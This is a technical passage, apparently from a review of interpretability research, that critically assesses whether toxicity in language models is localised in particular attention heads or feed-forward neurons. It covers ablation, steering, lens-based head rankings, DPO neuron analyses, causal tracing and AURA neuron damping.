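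However, ablating the 36 heads left almost 84% of the toxicity. Much less should have remained if these heads were necessary for toxic output, although other heads may have compensated. Perplexity also rose by 24%, so some of the reduction in toxicity may come from general damage to the text. The experiment didn't include an ablation of random heads, which would have shown how much. The 36 heads are 3.5% of the model's total, so the reduction of about 16% is larger than their number alone would suggest, but it is far too small to show that toxicity is causally concentrated in them.

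Steering the same number of top-ranked heads with the global vector reduced toxicity by 26.8%, more than removing them did, so part of the benefit of steering probably comes from what the vector adds to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues report no direct test of whether the 36 heads are sufficient to produce toxicity. One such test would be to copy the heads' outputs from a toxic run into a harmless one and see whether the continuation becomes toxic.

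The selected heads were also fine-tuned to have higher PNS scores, in an attempt to concentrate toxicity in them, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. Without steering, training 18 heads lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.220, and training 36 heads lowered it to 0.231. Training and steering the 36 heads lowered it to 0.169, compared with 0.183 for steering alone. Because the training objective rewards heads for encoding toxicity more clearly, even a complete success would show where the fine-tuned model encodes toxicity, not where the original model did.

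### More heads, stronger steering and a larger model

If a small set of heads were responsible for toxicity, steering more heads should stop helping once the set was complete. For LLaMA-3-8B it kept helping up to 72 heads, the largest number tested:

| Texts | 18 heads | 36 heads | 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.176 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| ParaDetox | 0.386 | 0.364 | 0.323 |

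On Implicit Hate, the second doubling of the number of heads helped more than the first. This pattern isn't universal, since on ParaDetox Qwen-7B did best with 36 heads and Vicuna-7B with 18. Steering more heads also makes the total push larger, which could lower toxicity even if only a few of them mattered. Still, these results don't show a natural boundary at 36 heads, and the best number differs between models.

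Stronger steering nearly eliminated toxicity, but no setting did so and kept the text fluent. Steering 72 heads at double strength reduced LLaMA-3-8B's toxicity on ParaDetox to 0.011, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 29.9 and the fluency rating from GPT-4o-mini fell from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2. Mistral-7B's toxicity fell to 0.046 with 18 heads at normal strength, with a perplexity of 71.8 and a fluency rating of 0.30.

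Steering the selected heads also lowers accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 36 heads steered at normal strength, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.7%, and at double strength it fell to 40.6%. Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.5% with 18 heads steered. Wang and colleagues consider these losses small and infer that the heads are largely separate from those used for reasoning. Without a comparison with random heads, the losses can't show whether this is true.

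The method had very little effect on Vicuna-13B, the one larger model that Wang and colleagues tested. The model's toxicity was 0.213 without steering and between 0.204 and 0.215 in the four steered settings, a reduction of 4% at best and a slight increase at worst. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' claim to have confirmed that the method generalises to larger models. The results table labels the steered runs "ITI (corrected)", where ITI stands for inference-time intervention, so it is unclear whether these heads were chosen by PNS score or by probe accuracy.

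## Choosing heads by the words they write

Another way to choose heads is to translate each head's output into vocabulary words and pick the heads with the most toxic words. Unlike probe accuracy and the necessity-and-sufficiency score, this method is based on the words a head promotes.

### Decoding a head's output

A head adds $o = W_O z$ to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the score of token $w$ is $e_w \cdot o$ (ignoring normalisation), where $e_w$ is the token's output vector. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this way of reading activations, called the logit lens, in 2020 for the residual stream, and it works the same way for a single head.

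Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, suggest that the logit lens reads heads poorly because training fits the output matrix only to the stream after the last layer. Their alternative is a trained lens. Most trained lenses have this form:

$$Q(w) \propto \exp\left(e_w \cdot \eta(L\,o + b)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's final normalisation, and $L$ and $b$ are a matrix and a vector that the researchers train. With $L = I$ and $b = 0$, this is the logit lens. Training brings $Q$ as close as possible to the model's own next-token prediction $P$ by minimising

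$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Sakarvadia and colleagues instead trained one matrix per head that maps the head's output directly to the vocabulary. The matrices for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have about 5.5 billion parameters in total, roughly 44 times as many as the model itself.

The richer word lists from a trained lens are less reliable evidence of what a head does. The logit lens uses only the model's own weights, so each score is a term in a sum that the model computes. A trained lens is closer to a probe whose labels are the model's predictions. If a head's output merely correlates with an insult that a later layer will produce, the lens learns to list that insult, even if the head does nothing to promote it.

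In one example, GPT-2 Small completed "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the" with "Ku Klux Klan". The top 50 tokens from the trained lens for head 8 in layer 9 included "Negro", "Confederacy" and "Confederate". Sakarvadia and colleagues present this as a reason to investigate the head and leave causal tests of their lenses to future work.

### Counting toxic words in GPT-2

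In *Mind Your Manners* (2024), Pettyjohn, Hudson and colleagues used these lenses to rank attention heads. They ran GPT-2 Small on 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts, decoded every head, and counted how many of each head's top 50 tokens appeared in a dictionary of toxic words.

They then built a vector from the output vectors of the toxic words decoded from the top head, and subtracted a multiple of it from that head's output. Toxicity fell by about 29.1% and perplexity rose by 5.2%. When they built the vector from the whole dictionary instead, the model collapsed, so the decoded words were useful for choosing a direction.

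The result is weaker evidence about the head. As with inference-time intervention, a fixed bias would have had the same effect, and the experiment did not include random heads for comparison.

### OmniLens at 8B and 70B

One lens per head takes too many parameters for larger models, about 538 billion for LLaMA-3-8B. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) introduced OmniLens, which uses fewer parameters by restricting each lens matrix to $L = I + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices of rank 64. This let them train 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B, six per layer and two more at the ends of the model.

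They decoded each head through the lens for its layer's whole attention output, so they never trained a lens on single heads. The comparison covers four kinds of lens:

- The sampled lens learns to match the model's 512 most probable tokens and a random sample of the rest.
- The truncated lens learns to match only the most probable tokens.
- The full-rank lens has no restriction on $L$. At 8B it reads the residual stream, which is a slight mismatch for attention heads.
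- The logit lens has no training.

The researchers ran each model on 200 toxic Wikipedia comments and counted the toxic words among each head's top 50 tokens at the last position. The two right-hand columns give shares of all the toxic words found.

| Model | Lens | Toxic words found | Top head | Top five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Logit | 38,753 | 6.8% | 29% |
| | Sampled | 23,858 | 7.3% | 30% |
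| | Truncated | 16,582 | 10.5% | 32% |
| | Full-rank | 13,586 | 11.5% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Logit | 94,077 | 6.4% | 16% |
| | Sampled | 9,395 | 12.4% | 35% |
| | Truncated | 24,641 | 7.6% | 20% |
| | Full-rank | 62,121 | 7.0% | 19% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | Logit | 407,752 | 0.8% | 3% |
| | Sampled | 29,699 | 3.2% | 10% |

The paper's main text gives the 35% figure for LLaMA-3-8B, but the share was only 16% to 20% with the other three lenses. Retraining with other random seeds gave 31% to 35% for the sampled lens and 11% to 20% for the truncated one. Both the degree of concentration and the amount of toxicity detected therefore depend heavily on the lens. The logit lens found ten times as many toxic words as the sampled lens in the same activations.

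At 8B, head 24 in layer 23 ranked as the strongest head under the logit lens and under all three trained lenses with every seed. About 30 of the head's top 50 words were toxic under the logit lens, compared with about six under the sampled lens. Agreement was poor further down the ranking. The rank correlation over all heads was 0.41 between the sampled and truncated lenses and 0.12 between the sampled and logit lenses. At 70B, the correlation between the sampled and logit lenses fell to 0.02.

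The signal is no more evenly spread across heads at 70B than at 8B, but a fixed number of heads captures less of it. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe it as much more diffuse at 70B because the top five heads carry only 10% of it. However, the 70B model has 5,120 heads and the 8B model has 1,024. With the sampled lens, the top five heads carry about 70 times as much of the signal at 8B as they would if all heads carried equal shares, and about 100 times as much at 70B.

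### Ablating the flagged heads

To test whether the flagged heads matter, the researchers set the output of the top 15 to zero and had the model continue toxic prompts. They scored the continuations with Toxic-BERT, one of the Detoxify classifiers. These are the results for LLaMA-3-8B on 100 prompts:

| Heads removed | Change in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.66 |
| 15 chosen with the sampled lens | −16.7% | 9.9 |
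| 15 chosen with the truncated lens | +0.4% | 9.8 |
| 15 chosen with the full-rank lens | −0.8% | 9.8 |
| 15 chosen with the logit lens | −7.3% | 10.1 |
| 15 random heads (average of three draws) | +5.2% | 9.8 |

The sampled lens gave the best selection. Its 16.7% is close to the 16.4% that Wang and colleagues got by ablating 36 heads chosen with the necessity-and-sufficiency score. But each result comes from a single run, and Pettyjohn and colleagues say that differences of a few points are within the noise.

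Head 24 in layer 23 ranks first under all four lenses, so every selection in the table except the random ones includes it. Removing it along with 14 others changed toxicity by less than 1% in two of the four cases. The head with the most toxic words therefore can't cause much of the toxic output by itself, unless removing the other 14 heads cancelled its effect.

Subtracting a toxic direction worked better than ablation, lowering toxicity by 18% to 28% while raising perplexity to between 11.5 and 12.7. The truncated lens gave the largest reduction, although ablating the heads it flagged had not helped. However, the subtraction changed the whole attention output of the 7 to 11 layers that contained flagged heads, so it tests the choice of layers and direction but gives little evidence about individual heads.

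At 70B, ablating the flagged heads reduced toxicity by 4.1% and ablating random heads reduced it by 0.5%, a difference that means little with only 40 prompts. Pettyjohn and colleagues suggest that ablation works only when the signal is concentrated enough, though they acknowledge that this explanation is observational. The test was also weaker at 70B because it ablated only 15 heads, which are 0.3% of that model's heads but 1.5% of the smaller model's. Ablating about 75 heads would have been a closer comparison.

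### Beyond attention heads

OmniLens works on any activation as wide as the residual stream, so the researchers repeated the search at six kinds of location in each layer, covering attention, the feed-forward network and the residual stream. For each kind, they took the locations with the most toxic words, subtracted a toxic direction there, and chose the subtraction strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 10%.

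In the 8B model, subtracting the toxicity direction from the outputs of feed-forward layers worked best. It cut toxicity by 34%, 3.1 times as much as the original method, which targets attention heads. Subtracting it from the residual stream at the end of a layer came second, with a 27% cut. Yet feed-forward outputs had shown the fewest toxic words of any kind of location. The inputs to feed-forward layers had shown many, but subtracting the direction there made the model more toxic.

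Across the six kinds of location, the rank correlation between detected toxicity and the effect of intervening was −0.43. Two random rankings of six items have a correlation at least this far from zero about 42% of the time, so this result is too weak to show that locations with more detected toxicity are worse places to intervene. The safer conclusion is that the word counts gave no useful guidance about where to intervene, which is still a problem for a method that chooses its targets by counting words.

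The best target also differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, subtracting at the input to attention removed 2.2 times as much toxicity as the original method, but in the 8B model it had almost no effect. Each result again comes from a single run, and the lenses came from an earlier training schedule than those used for the head rankings. But the strong result for feed-forward outputs fits other evidence that feed-forward neurons write toxic words in many layers.

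### Head Pursuit

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) rank heads by how much of each head's output can be rebuilt from the output vectors of a given list of words. The method doesn't require training a lens.

They record the head's output $o_i$ on each of many prompts and run an algorithm called matching pursuit. It picks the word $w$ with the largest total $\sum_i |e_w \cdot r_i|$, where $r_i$ is the part of $o_i$ not yet explained. It then finds the best approximation $\hat{o}_i$ to every output using all the words picked so far, updates $r_i = o_i - \hat{o}_i$, and repeats, typically 50 times. The head's score is the share of its output that the words explain:

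$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert o_i - \hat{o}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

Matching pursuit with one step on one prompt is equivalent to the logit lens. The extra steps avoid redundant words. If "idiot" and "idiots" have nearly the same vector, the logit lens lists both, but once matching pursuit has picked "idiot", "idiots" explains little of what remains. For one head in Mistral-7B, matching pursuit over the whole vocabulary picked "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", while the logit lens listed "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February".

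For toxicity, the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They built the word list by having Llama-3.1-8B extract the words that made Mistral's responses harmful. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, with an instruction not to say anything nice, and from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a benchmark of prompts written to provoke harmful responses.

They then multiplied the output of the top-ranked heads by −1. This is a stronger intervention than ablation, because if a head contributes $t$ to the score of an insult, ablation removes $t$ and flipping the sign removes $2t$. As a control, they flipped ten random sets of other heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set. The table gives the number of toxic responses relative to the unedited model. For the random sets, it gives the median and the range of the middle half.

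| Prompts | Heads flipped | Matching pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 (0.94–1.13) |
| | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 (0.89–1.05) |
| | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 (1.00–1.22) |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 (0.92–0.98) |
| | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) |
| | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) |

This is better evidence for special heads than the OmniLens ablations, because the random control sets match the layers of the chosen heads, and the chosen heads did better than the middle half of those sets in all six rows. Flipping 32 heads, about 3% of the total, halved the number of toxic responses on TET. But it left two thirds of them on RealToxicityPrompts, where flipping 32 heads was barely better than flipping 16.

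Basile and colleagues also counted toxic words that they had left out of the list used to choose heads. With 32 heads flipped, the count fell to 0.72 of its original level on RealToxicityPrompts and 0.56 on TET, so the heads affect more than the listed words. Basile and colleagues did not report fluency for this experiment. Some of the reduction on RealToxicityPrompts could also come from the model less closely following the instruction to be unpleasant.

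Flipping 32 random heads made the model somewhat more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) suggests this happened because the random sets exclude the toxic heads and so disrupt heads that favour harmless text. If so, the control slightly overstates the advantage of the chosen heads, since a fully random set would sometimes include toxic ones.

### Steering the chosen heads

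A follow-up paper, *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026), uses the same score to decide where to steer. It keeps the heads whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the model's average, which was 36 to 44 heads in the 7B and 8B models tested on TET. In each head, it adds the difference of means between non-toxic and toxic examples, restricted to the directions of 20 toxicity-related words. The paper compares this with inference-time intervention on the same number of heads, chosen by probe accuracy. The table gives the share of toxic responses on TET, with perplexity in brackets.

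| Model | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by words (LocUS) | Word directions at every layer, no choice of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.237 (7.2) | 0.102 (8.1) | 0.020 (8.2) | 0.010 (10.1) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.241 (10.7) | 0.332 (11.0) | 0.026 (13.5) | 0.020 (14.5) |
| Llama-8B | 0.132 (9.4) | 0.145 (9.8) | 0.020 (14.3) | 0.024 (18.7) |

Tallini and colleagues attribute the gap between the two head-based methods to the difference between detecting toxicity and writing it. Linear probes could detect toxicity in a wide range of heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly along the toxic word directions. This explanation is plausible and matches the weak results for probe-selected heads in earlier ablations. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of heads, because LocUS also restricts the direction and, on two of the three models, raised perplexity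 much more.

Steering the residual stream at every layer along toxic word directions, without choosing any heads, reduced toxicity about as much as steering chosen heads did (last column). This is a problem for localising toxicity to a few heads. Choosing heads kept perplexity lower, which is useful in practice, but it wasn't necessary for removing toxic responses.

The method also worked on DeepSeek-67B, where steering 166 of 6,080 heads reduced the share of toxic responses from 0.286 to zero. This result is consistent with the failed ablation in LLaMA-3.3-70B, because Tallini and colleagues intervened on a share of heads about nine times as large and added a vector to them. Adding a vector can suppress toxic words even in heads that never promoted any.

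### What a word list can miss

A list of toxic words can find heads that promote swearing and explicit insults. Like the bad-word list in the global toxic subspace method, it will miss heads that mostly help to write polite contempt. Pettyjohn and colleagues acknowledge that their counts favour explicit toxicity. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that LocUS applies only where the property shows up as some difference in vocabulary. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection of heads.

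Extending the list would bring in false positives. The tokens that Li and colleagues found nearest to the toxic direction in OLMo-1B include "stupid" and "hate", but also "Gay", "Jews", "Normal", "prison" and fragments such as "clud". Including the names of groups would flag heads that only help the model discuss those groups, but leaving them out would miss many of the tokens near this direction.

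Even with a perfect list, a head that scores highly for toxic words may not cause toxic output, partly because the scores ignore the size of the head's contribution. Multiplying a head's output by 0.01 changes neither its word ranking under the logit lens nor its matching-pursuit score. If a head added 0.05 to the logit of "idiot" and nothing to any other word, the logit lens would rank "idiot" first, but removing the head would lower the word's probability by only about 5% of its value.

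The matching-pursuit score also ignores sign. If we replace every $o_i$ with $-o_i$, the same words explain the same share of the output. A head that suppresses insults therefore scores as high as one that promotes them, and flipping it would make the model more abusive. Flipping the chosen heads in Mistral reduced toxicity overall, so their net effect must have been to promote it, but some of them may have suppressed it.

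Heads may also be passing on what the text is about. In GPT-2 Small, the trained lens for head 8 in layer 9 gave mostly punctuation and common words for a request to correct a sentence's grammar. After Sakarvadia and colleagues added an instruction to print "Nazi", the same lens gave "Holocaust", "Reich" and "Hitler". A model needs this information whether it condemns Nazism or praises it, so toxic prompts will make such heads look toxic whatever the model writes next.

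The reverse error is to miss a head that causes toxic output because its own output doesn't decode to toxic words. In the invented model that answers insults with insults, for example, the output of the head that signals sincerity might not decode to anything in particular. Ablation could find this head, but counting toxic words would miss it.

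## Toxicity written by feed-forward neurons across layers

In the OmniLens experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, subtracting a toxic direction worked best at the outputs of feed-forward layers. Each of these outputs is the sum of the neurons' value vectors $v_i$, scaled by their activations $m_i$, so we can calculate how much each neuron writes along such a direction. In GPT-2, $m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$, where $k_i$ is the neuron's key vector. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models multiply this by a second factor:

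$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

The first factor is a gate that stays near zero unless $k_i \cdot x$ is large enough, and the second can have either sign. A gated neuron can therefore write either $v_i$ or $-v_i$ strongly, while a GPT-2 neuron's negative activations are always small.

If $W$ is the weight vector of a toxicity probe, the neuron's direct contribution to toxicity is

$$c_i = m_i\,\frac{v_i \cdot W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

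Suppose a value vector has a component of 0.5 along the toxic direction. The neuron adds 1 to the total when its activation is 2, and subtracts 1 when its activation is $-2$. A neuron whose value vector has a component of $-0.5$ does the reverse, so it writes toxicity when its activation is negative. We therefore need to know the sign of a neuron's activation to tell whether it promotes the words nearest to its value vector.

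### How much of DPO's effect toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used these contributions to test the earlier claim that DPO lowers toxicity in GPT-2 Medium mainly by making a few toxic neurons less active. They trained DPO versions of GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same kind of pairs.

They also trained a linear probe on each model's last-layer residual stream, using the Jigsaw comments, and the probes were 91.0% to 96.1% accurate. Subtracting the probe vector at the last layer lowered toxicity by 31% to 47%, so the GPT-2 result also holds for three newer models. The same doubts about what last-layer steering shows apply here too.

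In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues patched only the 256 neurons in each original model whose value vectors were most similar to the probe, setting their activations to the average levels in the DPO model. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, the patch should have reproduced most of its effect. The table gives average Detoxify scores for continuations of 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts prompts, including results from two later experiments.

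| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| 55% of neurons changed by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

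The 256 neurons explain at most a quarter of DPO's effect, and almost none of it in two of the models. A stricter definition, which requires a toxic word among the ten tokens nearest to a neuron's value vector, left between 3 and 59 neurons per model. Patching those neurons explained 19.7% of the effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the other models.

### Four groups and two opposing totals

To find where the rest of the effect came from, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution fell during DPO:

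$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less toxicity than before, and the rest wrote more. Within each layer, the decreases and increases nearly cancelled, leaving a small net reduction. This reduction tended to be largest in late layers, though that may be partly because the probe comes from the last layer.

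Yang and colleagues then divided the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether each neuron's value vector points along or against the toxic direction and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share in GPT-2 Medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
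| Toxic | Negative | Falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Rises towards zero | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The earlier account covered only the top row. Many anti-toxic vectors are toxic vectors with the sign reversed. Multiplying them by $-1$ and decoding the result gives swear words.

Patching all four groups matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. As a check, the researchers patched only the neurons that had come to write more toxicity. This made all four models more toxic, and GPT-2's score rose from 0.545 to 0.853. So the total along the probe direction affects the output, and a great many neurons contribute to that total.

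The division into four groups shows less than it seems to, because selecting neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ guarantees that activations fall for toxic vectors and rise for anti-toxic ones. This is because DPO hardly changes the value vectors, so $\Delta_i$ is approximately $(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}})$ times the neuron's component along the toxic direction. Across all neurons, the correlation between the change in activation and the similarity to the probe was at most 0.004 in every model, and Yang and colleagues call the changes largely random. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, though, even a very slight tendency can add up to a clear net shift.

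In Llama and Gemma, patching the four groups reduced toxicity slightly less than DPO did, but the cancellation implies that it should have reduced toxicity far more. If 520 neurons each lower the total by 1 and 480 each raise it by 1, the net change is $-40$, but patching only the 520 helpful neurons changes it by $-520$. Something besides the feed-forward total along this one direction must therefore matter, such as DPO's changes to attention or other toxic directions.

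The 2.5% to 24% range is also approximate, because the effect of patching one set of neurons depends on what else has changed. In Llama, patching the whole first group, about 61,000 neurons, lowered toxicity by only 0.008, the same as patching 256 neurons. Patching the last group after the other three lowered it by 0.113. The toxicity score seems to respond little until the combined change is large enough, so a set patched alone may appear less important than it is. Patching everything except the 256 toxic neurons would be a useful check.

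### Changing half the neurons by 1%

Yang and colleagues turned these findings into a method that needs no fine-tuning. They take the 55% of neurons ranked highest for similarity to the probe within each group, and change each activation by a fraction $\alpha = 0.01$ of its size:

$$m_i \leftarrow m_i - \alpha\,|m_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i \cdot W)$$

Each edit lowers the neuron's own contribution by $\alpha\,|m_i|\,|v_i \cdot W| / \lVert W \rVert$, so nothing cancels at that layer. The edits matched DPO in Llama and beat it in the other three models (last row of the first table). Perplexity was also better than with DPO. However, word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221. A comparison with the same edits along a random direction would show how much of the effect is specific to toxicity.

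The method worked nearly as well without a probe. The researchers replaced $W$ with the average embedding of five swear words minus the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing 60% of neurons along this vector gave toxicity scores between 0.162 and 0.258. The swear-word vector can therefore achieve most of the reduction in Detoxify scores, which fits the suspicion that the probe direction mostly represents swearing.

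These results resemble the invented model with a thousand small contributors, except that here many components also act in the opposite direction. They show that a linear representation doesn't imply localisation. A linear probe detects toxicity with over 90% accuracy, and moving the activations along its direction changes the output, but no small set of neurons accounts for the change that DPO makes.

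However, the experiments show how DPO removes toxicity, which may differ from how the original model produced it. DPO penalises large departures from the original model, which Yang and colleagues suggest is why the changes are spread so thinly. Toxicity could have a compact source even if training suppresses it through many small changes elsewhere. Duan and colleagues' neuron ablations had a small effect, which is more direct evidence against a compact source.

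It is also unclear which neurons should count as toxic. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-2's single toxicity direction with three, roughly for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, 74.7% of value vectors pointed along at least one of them and against another. After DPO, a similar share of neurons wrote less toxicity along one direction and more along another.

### Tracing toxic continuations in GPT2-XL

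In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of toxicity in the original model. They selected 1,298 prompts that score below 0.5 for toxicity but lead the 48-layer GPT2-XL to write toxic text. They then used causal tracing, a form of activation patching designed to locate facts.

Causal tracing starts by adding noise to part of the prompt so that the model no longer produces its usual next word. The researcher then restores the original activations at one layer (or a few neighbouring ones) and measures how much of that word's probability returns. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise added to "Space Needle". If restoring a layer brings back most of the probability, that layer carries enough information to identify the city.

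Das and colleagues added the noise to the most toxic phrase in each prompt, as scored by Perspective, and tracked the first word of the toxic continuation. Restoring feed-forward outputs had the largest effect in the first six layers.

They then edited feed-forward layers with MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts stored in model weights. The edit made the model continue each prompt with either the first word of a harmless reply or a stock refusal. The table gives the share of toxic continuations when they edited several layers at once, with perplexity on the prompts in brackets.

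| Layers edited | Harmless word as target | Refusal as target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% (78.2) | 62.9% (78.2) |
| Random layers | 45.8% (129.0) | 28.6% (106.1) |
| Random layers among the first 15 | 57.7% (133.0) | 37.4% (133.0) |
| Layers chosen by tracing | 57.4% (98.9) | 53.4% (105.6) |

With a refusal as the target, editing random layers removed more than half of the toxic continuations, while editing the traced layers removed only 15%. Perplexity was almost the same for both. However, Das and colleagues saw degenerate text after random edits, which perplexity on the prompts could easily miss, and GPT-3.5 rated the text as more coherent after traced edits. The 28.6% figure also seems to come from a single random choice of layers, so another choice might have done worse.

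Tracing was more useful for deletion, which makes the toxic word less likely without supplying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers did less damage to the model than deletion in random early layers (a perplexity of 102.4 compared with 125.9), but it left more continuations toxic (22.3% compared with 19.4%).

### Why tracing and editing disagree

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already found the same mismatch for facts. It traced 652 facts that GPT-J states correctly, then tried to overwrite each one at various layers with ROME, a method that edits one feed-forward layer. If facts were easiest to change where the model stores them, edits would have worked best at layers with large tracing effects, but they did not.

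The tracing effect was a poor predictor of whether an edit succeeded. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the two was $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need some care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, whose success varied more, and for erasing a fact, the task most like detoxification. Across all methods and tasks, the tracing effect explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

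Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Tracing identifies where a particular run of the model carries the information, while editing identifies where a change can alter the output. Because of the residual stream, these can easily be different layers. Suppose that layer 3 adds 5 to the total along a direction that promotes an insult, and no other layer adds anything. Restoring layer 3 in a noisy run brings the insult back, so tracing correctly picks that layer. But an edit that adds $-5$ at layer 20 cancels the insult just as well as an edit at layer 3. Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with facts, in that many layers could store a given fact but only some do.

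A mismatch can be expected for toxicity for a further reason. Das and colleagues put the noise on the provocative phrase in the prompt, so tracing is used to find the layers that process this phrase. Different layers may later write the insult, and Yang and colleagues found the largest changes in toxic writing late in the network.

### Damping the neurons that respond to toxic text

The best evidence for a relatively small set of toxic neurons comes from *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Apple. They selected neurons by what activates them instead of by what the neurons write. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences and used each neuron's highest activation in a sentence as a toxicity score. A neuron's AUROC measures how well this score separates the two sets. The paper counts any output of a linear layer outside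 the attention blocks as a neuron.

In MPT-7B, setting a small number of the top-ranked neurons to zero reduced toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity. Halving the neurons' activations worked much better and remained useful for up to about 4,000 neurons. The best setting cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Halving the activations of random sets of neurons left toxicity almost unchanged and raised perplexity.

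The best number of neurons differs between models, so Suau and colleagues also proposed a version called AURA that needs no tuning. It multiplies the activation of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

$$1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5) = 2\,(1 - \mathrm{AUROC})$$

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its activation, and one with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90%. The strongest damping factors in the models were about 0.2 to 0.3, so the best single neurons had AUROCs of roughly 0.85 to 0.9.

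AURA lowered Mistral-7B's toxicity, as scored by a RoBERTa-based classifier, from 0.380 to 0.173 and raised its perplexity from 6.24 to 6.96. GPT2-XL's toxicity fell less, from 0.382 to 0.289. Human annotators judged AURA's continuations to be about half as toxic on average as those of the unedited models. Perplexity sometimes understated the side effects. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.2 to 22.7, though the researchers attribute part of this drop to longer answers that the strict marking rejected.

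Damping these neurons reduced toxicity proportionally more on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. In Falcon-7B, toxicity fell from 0.286 to 0.087 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.737 to 0.522 on toxic ones. This suggests that damping does more than stop the model from detecting that a prompt is toxic.

The MPT-7B result comes closer to showing that toxicity is causally concentrated than any result for attention heads, since intervening on the selected neurons removed more than half of the toxicity and intervening on random ones removed almost none. But the selected set contains thousands of neurons, and AURA acts on far more. Setting all the neurons that AURA damps to zero pushed MPT-7B's perplexity above 1,000, so the model clearly uses them for more than toxicity.

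These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who asked how much of DPO's effect passes through 256 particular neurons. Suau and colleagues chose more neurons, by a different criterion, and usually turned them down much further than DPO does. Their choice of neurons also depends on the labelled data. AURA failed to counteract some instructions to be unethical or foolish, and Suau and colleagues attribute this to the Jigsaw sentences not covering those concepts.

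### Interpretable neurons and the source of toxicity

In late 2026, several researchers argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. If they are right, we could list a model's toxic neurons with more confidence, but this would not by itself show that toxicity is localised.

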